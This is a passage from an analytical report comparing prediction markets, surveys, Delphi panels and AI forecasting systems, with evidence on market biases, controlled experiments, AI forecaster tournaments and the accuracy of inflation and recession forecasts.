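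Log utility is also a strong assumption. It implies that, at a price of 15.2 cents, the economist at 3% would stake 80% of her wealth on No. Wolfers and Zitzewitz so tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price usually stayed within about a point of the mean. The gap grew as beliefs spread out, and it was largest for prices near zero or $1. Their reply is convincing for a close election, but less so for dramatic AI outcomes, because informed people disagree widely about these and most consider them unlikely.

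### Money locked up for years

Manski, Wolfers and Zitzewitz all treat the payout as immediate. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) accounts for the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose that the true chance of an event is 10%, the contract settles in nine years, safe bonds pay 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest. A dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, today. To a risk-neutral trader who knows the true chance, Yes is worth 10% of 70 cents, so he buys it only below about 7 cents. No is worth 90% of 70 cents, or about 63 cents. Since No costs $1 minus the price of Yes, he buys No only if the price of Yes is above about 37 cents. At any price in between, he leaves his money in bonds and does not correct the price.

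| Time to settlement | He buys Yes below | He sells Yes above |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10.0 cents | 10.3 cents |
| One year | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Four years | 8.5 cents | 23.1 cents |
| Nine years | 7.0 cents | 36.8 cents |

The range is lopsided because betting against an unlikely event takes more money than betting on it. At a price of 20 cents, a seller who thinks the event has a 10% chance puts up 80 cents for an expected payout of 90, a return of 1.3% a year over nine years. He might still sell if he expected the price to fall soon, since traders can get out early. But the price will fall only if other people push it down, and they have the same weak incentive to sell.

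A trader who is certain the event won't happen would still pay only 70 cents for No, so he wouldn't sell Yes below 30 cents. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Gebele and Matthes report that No traded at about 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but it also offered a return of about 4.2% to anyone willing to wait.

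Interest on the collateral narrows the range. If the exchange in the nine-year example paid 3% a year, compounded, on both sides' stakes, the informed trader would buy below about 9 cents and sell above about 20. If it paid the full 4%, both limits would be 10 cents. But traders can't count on today's rate lasting nine years. As of June 2026, according to Gebele and Matthes, Kalshi paid interest on collateral at a rate it could change, and Polymarket paid 4% on selected long-dated positions.

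Exchanges can also return part of the stake early. If a market divides growth into ranges, at most one range can be right, so a trader who holds one No share on each of two ranges is sure to collect at least $1. In some markets, Polymarket lets traders convert such holdings and get that dollar back immediately. With eight possible outcomes, conversion can shrink the discount on a near-certain No to about a seventh of its usual size.

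Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets from the now-closed exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger in political markets, where events at those prices happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time, and in prices from more than 100 days before settlement. Unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced, as waiting costs would produce. But the longest of these markets ran for 649 days, so the data can't show how large the errors become over nine years.

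On Polymarket, too, likely events were more underpriced the further off settlement was. Gebele and Matthes estimated how much of this pattern comes from traders' money being locked up until settlement. They took contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven consecutive days and didn't later reverse. At each distance from settlement, they treated the highest prices among these contracts as the price of a nearly certain dollar and adjusted other prices accordingly. The adjustment removed 48% to 88% of the pattern. The 88% estimate assumes that traders demand a return of almost 7% a year, part of which may be compensation for real doubt about the outcome.

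### What a dollar is worth if the event happens

A risk premium is the part of a price that reflects how much traders would value money if the event happened, rather than how likely they think it is. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude it by assuming that the event changes traders' wealth only through the contract. That assumption is reasonable for a contract on an Oscar winner but not for one on mass unemployment, which could reduce traders' wealth directly.

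Suppose traders agree that mass unemployment has a 10% chance, and that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them in that outcome because many would have lost their salaries. They will pay more than 10 cents for Yes, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The price is

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.18

Very fast growth has the opposite effect and lowers the price. If traders expect a boom to make them so much richer that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them, a contract on a 10% chance of that boom sells for 0.05/0.95, or about 5 cents. Someone who took both prices at face value would think the slump was more than three times as likely as the boom, though traders consider them equally likely.

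With AI, even the direction of the risk premium is uncertain. AI could put office workers out of work and make shareholders rich, so an unemployment contract might be priced too high or too low depending on which group trades it. Diercks and colleagues caution that Kalshi's prices include risk premiums, and that its many small investors may affect the size of those premiums. The median trade in Bürgi and colleagues' data was $35, which suggests that few people use Kalshi to insure a salary, so the premiums are probably small at present. They could grow if large investors began to hedge there.

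Doubt about being paid mostly affects the Yes side of contracts on extreme outcomes. If the economy grew by 30% a year or collapsed, the exchange might fail, or the agency that publishes the deciding statistic might stop work. Buyers of No have less reason to worry, because they win in futures where the exchange probably still operates. If traders thought the exchange would pay in only half of the futures with very fast growth, the price in the example above would fall from 5 cents to under 3. A Yes contract on a catastrophe that left nobody able to collect would be worthless, however likely the catastrophe was.

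### How the errors vary by price, subject and time

The tendency to overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones is called the favorite-longshot bias, which researchers first documented in horse racing. Waiting costs can produce it, but it also appears in contracts that are about to settle. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts, all within ten days of the market closing. Prices were informative overall and became more accurate as closing approached. But buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

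Losses this large can come from small errors in probability. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, before fees. Traders have little incentive to correct the error, because a seller has to put up 95 cents to make an average of 2 cents.

Fees explain some of the losses. Kalshi's fee for takers was 6.3% of the stake on a 10-cent contract and 0.7% on a 90-cent one. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (2023) showed that fees make cheap contracts the worst investment even if traders' beliefs are right on average. Fees also keep out people whose beliefs are close to the price, because their expected gain doesn't cover the fee. In his model, these people have the most accurate beliefs.

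But makers, who paid no fees in this period, also lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias was strongest in the fifth of markets with the least trading, but among the rest, busier markets were no less biased.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied how calibration depends on the subject and the time remaining, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each combination, Le estimated a slope *b* that converts a price *p* into a corrected probability:

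*p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ)

A slope of 1 means the prices need no correction. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before settlement. The last column of the table applies the formula to the 12-cent price used earlier for the contract on unemployment above 8%.

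| Subject (Kalshi) | Slope 12 to 24 hours before | Slope over a month before | What 12 cents means over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 3% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 | 3% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 6% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 6% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 8% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 13% |

Economic indicators belong to finance in this classification, so the corrected figure for the unemployment contract would be 8%. But Le suggests that political prices stay near the middle because confident partisans bet heavily on both sides and cancel each other out. If people with strong views about AI traded the unemployment contract the same way, the better estimate might be 3%. The last two columns also combine contracts with five weeks left and contracts with a year or more left, so the corrections are rough guides at best for 2030.

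The two studies' findings on short horizons seem to conflict. Le finds finance prices almost perfectly calibrated in the last day, while Bürgi and colleagues find the favorite-longshot bias in every category. Part of the reason may be that Le leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95. A third of the prices Bürgi and colleagues collected were 10 cents or less, where the bias is worst.

### Thin markets, manipulators and insiders

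Many markets are so small that one person can move the price. Half of the Kalshi contracts in the study by Bürgi and colleagues attracted less than about $9,000 in total, counting both sides. In the April 2025 inflation market, about $3,400 would have bought every Yes contract on offer at 33 cents or less. A jump of a few cents in such a market may reflect important news or the purchases of one trader.

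Someone who wanted the public to expect mass unemployment could buy Yes contracts on that outcome to raise the price. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such attempts can make prices more accurate, because the money that manipulators stand to lose attracts informed traders. Page and Clemen describe the wider evidence as mixed. Several experiments found that markets resist manipulation, but Hansen and colleagues reported in 2004 that people had manipulated prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange. The claim in *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting* that markets are "impervious to manipulation" is therefore too strong.

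Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on informed traders having a reason to trade against a manipulator. In the nine-year example without interest, if a manipulator pushed the price from 10 cents to 30, a risk-neutral trader who knew that the true chance was 10% would still prefer bonds.

Some traders have inside information. An employee of an AI company may know when its next model will come out, and a government statistician may see the jobs figure before the public does. Their trades bring the price closer to the truth, but the market makers on the other side lose money and may widen the spread or leave. Some insiders can also change the outcome. A manager who holds Yes on a contract about layoffs at her own company has a financial reason to order them.

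## Experiments that compare the methods on the same questions

The faults in market prices matter only if another method would have done better. Comparing a market with a survey of other people can't show whether one would have, because traders choose to trade, can watch one another's prices and may know more than the people who answer surveys. In a fair test, comparable people answer the same questions and only the method differs.

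### Four methods in a laboratory

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people. Eleven groups held an ordinary meeting. Eleven used the nominal group technique, in which members write estimates alone, discuss them and then write final estimates alone, much as in the IDEA protocol. Eleven completed a two-round Delphi on computers. The last eleven traded in prediction markets with play money. Because groups this small can't generate enough trading on their own, they traded with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell.

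Each group had an hour to answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, with an earlier figure for each as a starting point. For example, groups estimated the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The mean absolute error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for meetings, and the differences were not statistically significant. Compared with meetings on individual questions, Delphi did significantly better on two and significantly worse on none, while markets did significantly worse on three and significantly better on none.

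Graefe and Armstrong also averaged the estimates that members wrote before any discussion or trading. Across all ten questions, only Delphi was significantly more accurate than that average. The traders rated their method the hardest to use, although eight forecasting specialists had predicted that markets would come second to Delphi.

The design favored meetings over markets. Trading is supposed to combine information that different people hold, but the students all had roughly the same vague knowledge of these questions. Traders also had no way to explain why they bought or sold. The students had no boss to defer to, so the meetings avoided much of the social pressure that Delphi's inventors worried about. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, also reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasting problems, and suggests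 that markets are most useful when several group members have valid information. That is probably the case when forecasting AI's economic effects, since engineers and labor economists know different things.

### Markets against polls in a tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and used them to compare forecasting methods. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues found in an early analysis, *The Good Judgment Project*, that teams of forecasters and prediction markets both beat the average of individual forecasts.

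In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared the two methods on 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, and poll participants competed on Brier scores. Poll participants worked alone or in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

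Which method was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the answers in both seasons. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result, the team polls were more accurate than the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

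These volunteers enjoyed forecasting and returned to the same questions repeatedly. The formula gives more weight to recent forecasts, which economists who answer a survey once a year would not provide. It also needs questions that resolve early enough to show which forecasters are accurate.

### How the formula works

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used a version with three steps, whose settings came from an earlier year of the tournament:

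1. Keep only the most recent 20% of the forecasts.
2. Give each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 according to past accuracy, and raise it to the fourth power. The worst forecaster then counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the best.
3. Take the weighted average *p* and replace it with *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which moves it away from 50%.

Suppose ten people have forecast whether a country will hold an early election. Eight of them answered two months ago, and their average was 50%. Since then the government has lost its majority, and the other two have answered 80% and 60%. The simple average of all ten is 54%. Keeping only the two recent answers raises it to 70%. If the person at 80% has the best record and a weight of 1, and the other has a weight of 0.7, raising the weights to the fourth power cuts the second to 0.24, and the average becomes 76%. The last step moves the average further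 from 50%, to 91%.

If the country holds the election, the Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the simple average. If it doesn't, the score is 0.83, compared with 0.29.

The third step, called extremizing, makes sense when people have different evidence, even though nobody in the example gave an answer above 80%. Suppose two people start from 50% and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, which is exactly what the formula gives for an average of 70%. Random error in people's answers also pulls the average toward 50%, because someone whose real view is 97% has much more room to err downward than upward.

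If both people had read the same news story, however, 70% would have been right and 84% too confident. The formula also fails when the event's base rate is far from 50%. If the base rate is 2% and two people have separate clues that each raise their estimate to 10%, the clues together justify about 38%, but the formula lowers the average from 10% to about 1%. A panel that gives explosive growth a 10% chance might be in this position. Its members might also be giving vague answers about something very unlikely, in which case lowering the average would be correct.

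Growth and inflation forecasts often come as a whole distribution instead of one probability. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* extends the method to that case using a single adjustable number, and illustrates it with the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### Traders who also stated their beliefs

Dana and colleagues compared market prices with traders' stated beliefs. In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Traders had to state the probability of the event before the system accepted an order, so each question produced a price and a set of stated beliefs from the same people with the same information.

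Dana and colleagues count the errors on both "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score. The table shows half their figures to match the scale used so far.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.142 |
| Stated beliefs, most recent 20% | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the extremized beliefs | 0.105 |

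Nine-tenths of the gain from the formula came from the first two steps, and extremizing added little. The beliefs did slightly better than the price, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The last line is better evidence, because averaging the price with the beliefs beat the price alone on 85% of the questions (*p* = 0.004). The traders therefore knew things that their trades had not put into the price.

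As Atanasov and colleagues had also found, which method was more accurate depended on the time left before a question closed. The beliefs were more accurate in the first half of each question's duration, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 for the price, and the price was slightly better in the second half. According to a regression in the paper, when the gap between buying and selling prices is close to zero, the price is more accurate during the last three months and the beliefs are more accurate before that. With a gap of 10 cents, the price becomes more accurate only about a month and a half before the end.

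The beliefs' early lead came mostly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Waiting costs seem unlikely to explain most of that lead, because they should mainly distort calibration. Dana and colleagues also found that the extra information did not come from people who had placed orders but found no trading partner.

The design can't show how a poll would do without a market beside it, because every trader had seen the current price before stating a belief, which probably made the beliefs more accurate. Traders also couldn't lose money, and a market with real money at stake might have been harder to beat. People who traded on at least 25 questions got a $250 gift card however well they did, and competed only for a place on a leaderboard and an invitation to join the superforecasters, people with documented records of top accuracy. The ten most active traders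 placed about a third of all orders, so the price came largely from a small group.

### Will this study replicate?

Scientists' forecasts about one another's work allow a comparison of surveys and prediction markets among experts in their own field. In several projects, researchers repeated published experiments to see whether the results held up. Beforehand, other scientists estimated in a survey how likely each result was to replicate, then traded contracts on the outcomes. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the findings, counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer.

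A simple average nearly matched the market here, although it had done clearly worse than the market in the IARPA tournament. This is probably because everyone answered the survey at about the same time, so the average contained no outdated forecasts. The survey came before trading, which favored the market slightly because traders had already thought about every study. The questions suited both methods because they had clear answers and many similar past cases to learn from.

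### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that searches the news and prompts the model to reason about the evidence and give a probability, often several times. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which these systems answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers.

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of ten AI systems on 99 questions, most of them about events in the next few months. It chose the systems that had done best on other questions. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus divides the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability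 22% higher than the AI team did, such as 61% compared with 50%.

That was roughly the gap in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. With about a hundred questions, scores like these could come from a true gap of several points in either direction. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. The AI team did better on numerical questions, which matter most for economic forecasts, but there were only 21.

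People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, reports that Preseen's AI system came third in spring 2026. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that they finished first and second.

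A high rank in such a contest can mislead. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and it would take about 250 to tell apart the two forecasters in the first section's example. *AI forecasting in 2026* also describes how much rank depends on which competitors are counted. One of Metaculus's own simple systems came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but 33rd out of 54 among those who had answered most of the questions.

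ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute says grows less reliable over time.

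Forecasters also see the current price on the market questions and could do well by copying it. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model system with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. Dana and colleagues had earlier found that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices also improved accuracy. Language models also tend to hedge toward 50%, and moving their forecasts further from 50% improved them considerably.

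### Many AI forecasters, one opinion

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with those of the professionals whom the European Central Bank (ECB) surveys every quarter about inflation, growth and unemployment. The researchers used 2,368 versions of the prompt, each describing a different expert. The comparison covers 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025, but the model's training data ran to October 2023 and may have contained the answers for most of them, so only the last six rounds are a real test.

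In those rounds, neither the model nor the professionals were consistently better. For current-year growth, the mean absolute error was 0.17 points for the model and 0.20 for the professionals. For current-year inflation, it was 0.10 for the model and 0.01 for the professionals. Six rounds are too few to show which is more accurate. The prompts also included past survey medians, so the model may have done well partly by staying close to the professionals' earlier forecasts.

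The 2,368 simulated experts hardly disagreed. For growth in the next year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.05 points, compared with 0.26 for the professionals. Averaging forecasts reduces squared error by the square of their standard deviation, which was about 0.066 for the professionals and 0.002 for the simulated panel. Asking the model 2,368 times was therefore hardly better than asking it once. Removing the expert descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy.

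Averaging helps when each run finds its own evidence. The agents in Alur and colleagues' system search the news independently, and individual runs vary so much that a plain average of several is hard to improve on. But adding many weak systems makes the combined forecast worse. In summer 2026, the top ten AI systems in the Metaculus tournament scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

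Some economic questions have no human forecasts to compare with. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results, which came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average result of the other papers. Experiments like these test one program on a few thousand people at most, so accuracy on them doesn't show that a model can predict AI's effect on a whole economy. But a panel could use such forecasts as evidence about, for example, how much retraining helps displaced workers.

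### Using cheap forecasts in polls and thin markets

Alexander (2026) tried a commercial AI forecaster in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and one forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, weekly updates on all 113 of Dana and colleagues' questions would have cost about $13,000 in total. The gift cards could have cost up to ten times as much.

AI forecasts would improve polls mainly because they can be kept up to date. Almost half of the formula's gain in Dana and colleagues' study came from discarding old answers, and most people don't return to a question every week. A few good systems that search independently could supply recent forecasts, while people contribute information that isn't on the web. But the formula would need different settings. Systems that read the same news have overlapping evidence, so extremizing their average when each system has already corrected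 its own forecast could make the result overconfident.

In thin markets, research may cost more than it can earn. The inflation market in the previous section had 105 contracts on offer at 32 cents. An AI forecaster that correctly put the chance at 36% would expect to make $4.20 on them, or $2.60 after the exchange's fee of $1.60, which doesn't cover the $8 cost of the research. One forecast can serve several contracts on the same inflation figure, but small markets will still attract too little research.

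People who use the price can avoid this problem by paying for the AI forecast themselves and averaging it with the price. Dana and colleagues' results suggest that this would help most early on and where the gap between buying and selling prices is wide. When they added stated beliefs to the price only during each question's first 30 days, they still got about half the improvement. Alur and colleagues found that an AI forecast adds information even in busy markets, where prices should be hardest to improve, so the gain in thinly traded markets is probably larger. The gain will shrink if traders and poll participants all consult the same few AI systems, because the price and the poll will then contain the same mistakes.

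### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Nearly all the questions in these experiments resolved within about a year. Those in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved by May, and Dana and colleagues' questions stayed open for just over three months on average. The six ECB rounds that are a real test have results only for the current and next calendar years. Graefe's field experiment on long-term problems, a partial exception, found no difference between markets and Delphi.

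The trend does not establish that polls would be far better than markets for 2035. In Dana and colleagues' regression, the advantage of the beliefs over the price grows by about 0.007 with every extra month, on the scale used here. Over nine years that would come to 0.76, three times the entire score of someone who always says 50%, so the trend must level off at some point, and the data can't show where. The formula's advantage might also disappear, since its weights depend on knowing who has been accurate, and a good record on three-month questions may be a poor guide to who understands the next decade.

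Alexander asked the commercial system for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040, and its estimate was 7%. Preseen's system put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. The three may agree because they are all good at forecasting, or because they relied on the same studies and the same history of failed vaccines. The forecasts cannot be scored before 2040 to help find out which.

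## The record on inflation, growth and unemployment

Economists have forecast inflation and growth over the next year in surveys for decades, and traders have bet on some of the same official statistics since 2002. Comparing the two is messier than running an experiment, because forecasters weren't randomly assigned to a survey or a market and the market forecast is often several days more recent. But many of the people involved work on these statistics for a living, and governments care about the outcomes.

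### Inflation a year ahead

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, compared four ways of forecasting US inflation over the following year. The first used statistical models based only on past inflation. The second added measures of economic activity, such as GDP growth or unemployment. The third used bond yields, which ought to reflect the inflation investors expect. The fourth used three surveys: the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Livingston survey, which polls economists twice a year, and the University of Michigan's survey of ordinary consumers.

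The table gives each method's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) divided by that of a simple model based on past inflation. A figure of 0.78 means the method's error was 22% smaller than the simple model's.

| Method | Forecasts from 1985 to 2002 | Forecasts from 1995 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model using past inflation | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Best model adding economic activity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
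| Best model adding bond yields | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Livingston survey | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Michigan consumer survey | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Each model row shows the best of many versions, chosen in hindsight, which favors the models. The surveys were still more accurate over the longer period. In the shorter one, a model that lets inflation switch between two patterns of behavior was slightly more accurate than the surveys. The consumers did almost as well as the economists, and correcting the surveys for past bias made them less accurate.

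The result is weaker evidence against markets than the paper's title suggests. Bond yields depend on real interest rates and the return investors demand for risk as well as on expected inflation, so a model has to extract the inflation forecast. The surveys' lead also depends on the period. From 1960 to 1985, when inflation rose into double digits and fell again, the Livingston survey's error was about 5% larger than the simple model's. Ang and colleagues suggest that professionals adjusted faster than the models to the calmer inflation after the mid-1980s, but warn that this advantage may not last.

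Inflation swaps allow a fairer test. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be, so the fixed rate is a direct price for inflation. *The Swaps Strike Back* (Diercks, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) compared one-year swaps with the Blue Chip survey of 40 to 50 forecasters over 218 months from 2004 to 2022. The mean absolute error was 1.38 percentage points for the swaps and 1.35 for the survey. The swaps were closer to the outcome in 56% of the months, but large misses in a few months raised their average error.

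Most of those bad months came in the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the first months of the pandemic, when swap rates implied falling prices. Investors were short of cash and few wanted to trade, so the rates were probably a poor guide to inflation. When the researchers dropped the 12 months in which swaps implied deflation, the swaps' error fell to 1.29 points and the survey's to 1.34. Anyone could have applied that rule at the time, since swap rates were public. But the researchers chose it knowing how badly swaps had done in those months, and it could leave a finance ministry without a swap forecast in a crisis, when it most needs one.

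On average, neither method was significantly more accurate, with or without the 12 months. Weighting the two about equally produced the smallest error. Dana and colleagues similarly got better forecasts by averaging market prices with traders' stated beliefs. Studies from 2013 and 2015 had found surveys more accurate, while several later ones found neither method clearly better.

Both methods did badly in absolute terms. They missed by more than 1.3 points in a period when inflation averaged 2.5%, and neither predicted the surge of 2021 and 2022. The survey's forecasts hardly moved from 2%. Good forecasts should vary less than outcomes, because much of inflation is unpredictable, but these varied too little to be of much use as a warning.

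### Recessions a year ahead

Growth forecasts are much less accurate when made further ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers consensus forecasts of annual GDP growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. The table shows how the consensus forecasts performed in those 153 cases.

| Date of the forecast | Recessions missed | Average error |
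|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 of 153 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 0.4 points too high |

Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. Their errors were about the same size as those of the consensus forecasts at every date, so averaging the two would have helped very little.

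Part of this failure comes from asking for a single number. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will still forecast growth, because growth is more likely. If a forecast of falling output counts as a 100% chance of recession and a forecast of growth as 0%, the consensus from April of the previous year was wrong in 156 of 1,306 cases. It missed 148 recessions and predicted eight that didn't happen. Its Brier score was 0.119, worse than the 0.103 from giving every country a 12% chance of recession every year. By October of the forecast year, the consensus scored 0.052, far better than the constant 12%.

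As recession warnings, the point forecasts made 20 months ahead were slightly worse than having no warning, though the same economists might have done better if asked for probabilities.

Between April and October of the year before, the economists lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by enough, and they tended to follow one small cut with another. This pattern is hard to attribute to the question format, because forecasters who use all the news as soon as it arrives should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

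An and colleagues consider two explanations for missed recessions. Forecasters may lack the information or models to see a recession coming, or they may see it and keep quiet because being wrong could hurt their reputations more than being right would help. The researchers also looked at booms, defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters missed these too, and in December of the boom year the consensus forecast was still about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues see this as some support for the first explanation, since economic models may be unable to produce big swings away from normal growth. But fear for their reputations could also keep forecasters from predicting a boom.

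Choosing years by their outcome exaggerates both results, because even an ideal forecaster would look too optimistic in years selected for terrible growth and too pessimistic in years selected for excellent growth. But that effect should be close to zero by December, when most of the year's data is out. An error of 1.5 points then suggests that a consensus forecast would underestimate an AI boom even while it was happening.

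### Anchoring and overconfidence

The slow revisions resemble a bias in forecasts of monthly statistics. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, examined consensus forecasts of monthly US releases from 1990 to 2006 and found significant evidence that forecasters stay too close to the previous months' figures.

Suppose employers have been adding 200,000 jobs a month and the latest evidence points to 100,000. Forecasters who give the old figure a weight of 30% will predict 130,000. Anyone who knows the weight can undo the bias: (130,000 − 0.3 × 200,000) / 0.7 = 100,000. Bond traders seem to do something like this. In the published version of the study, Campbell and Sharpe report that bond yields react only to the part of a forecast error that anchoring doesn't explain, apparently because traders had expected the rest.

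Anchoring causes little error when the economy is steady. But if AI reduced hiring a bit more each month, the consensus hiring forecast would be too high every month.

Professional forecasters are also overconfident. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities as well as point forecasts, and the psychologists Sandy Campbell and Don Moore reported in 2024 that they were on average 53% confident of being right but were right only 23% of the time. A group average is usually less overconfident than its members because their ranges cover different values. Still, the stated ranges in these surveys are probably too narrow, so they are likely to understate the risk of an extreme outcome.

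### Auctions on the next data release

In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning Economic Derivatives, the first market in US economic statistics backed by large investors. For payrolls, retail sales, an index of business confidence and weekly claims for unemployment benefits, investors could bet on the range in which the next figure would fall.

The auctions used the same betting system as racetracks. Investors had about an hour to place bets, and the organizers pooled the money and divided it among the winners. Because winners were paid from the pool, the auctions could offer many ranges without finding a seller for every buyer, as long as investors bet on different ones. The price of each range, known only when the last bet was in, gave its implied probability.

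On May 12, 2005, for example, investors bet on April's growth in retail sales, excluding cars. Their prices implied an average forecast of 0.72%, compared with 0.5% in the survey of economists. Later that day, the government reported 1.07%. The prices had implied a chance of about 22% that growth would be at least that high, while the survey gave only a single number, without probabilities.

Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, compared the auctions with the survey on 153 releases. To combine four different statistics, they divided each error by the typical size of the survey's errors in earlier years. The mean absolute error was 0.680 for the auctions and 0.719 for the survey. The auctions had smaller errors on all four statistics, but the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance.

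A second test estimated how best to weight the two forecasts when combining them. The best-fitting weights were 1.25 for the auction and −0.24 for the survey. The survey's weight was not significantly different from zero, so anyone who knew the auction price could have ignored the survey.

Timing probably explains part of this. The survey came out on the Friday before the release, and most auctions took place on the morning of the release. Gürkaynak and Wolfers tried to account for news in between by controlling for changes in stock prices and bond yields, and their conclusions hardly changed. But that adjustment only captures news that moved stocks or bonds. An employment report from a private payroll company might change the payroll forecast without moving either much.

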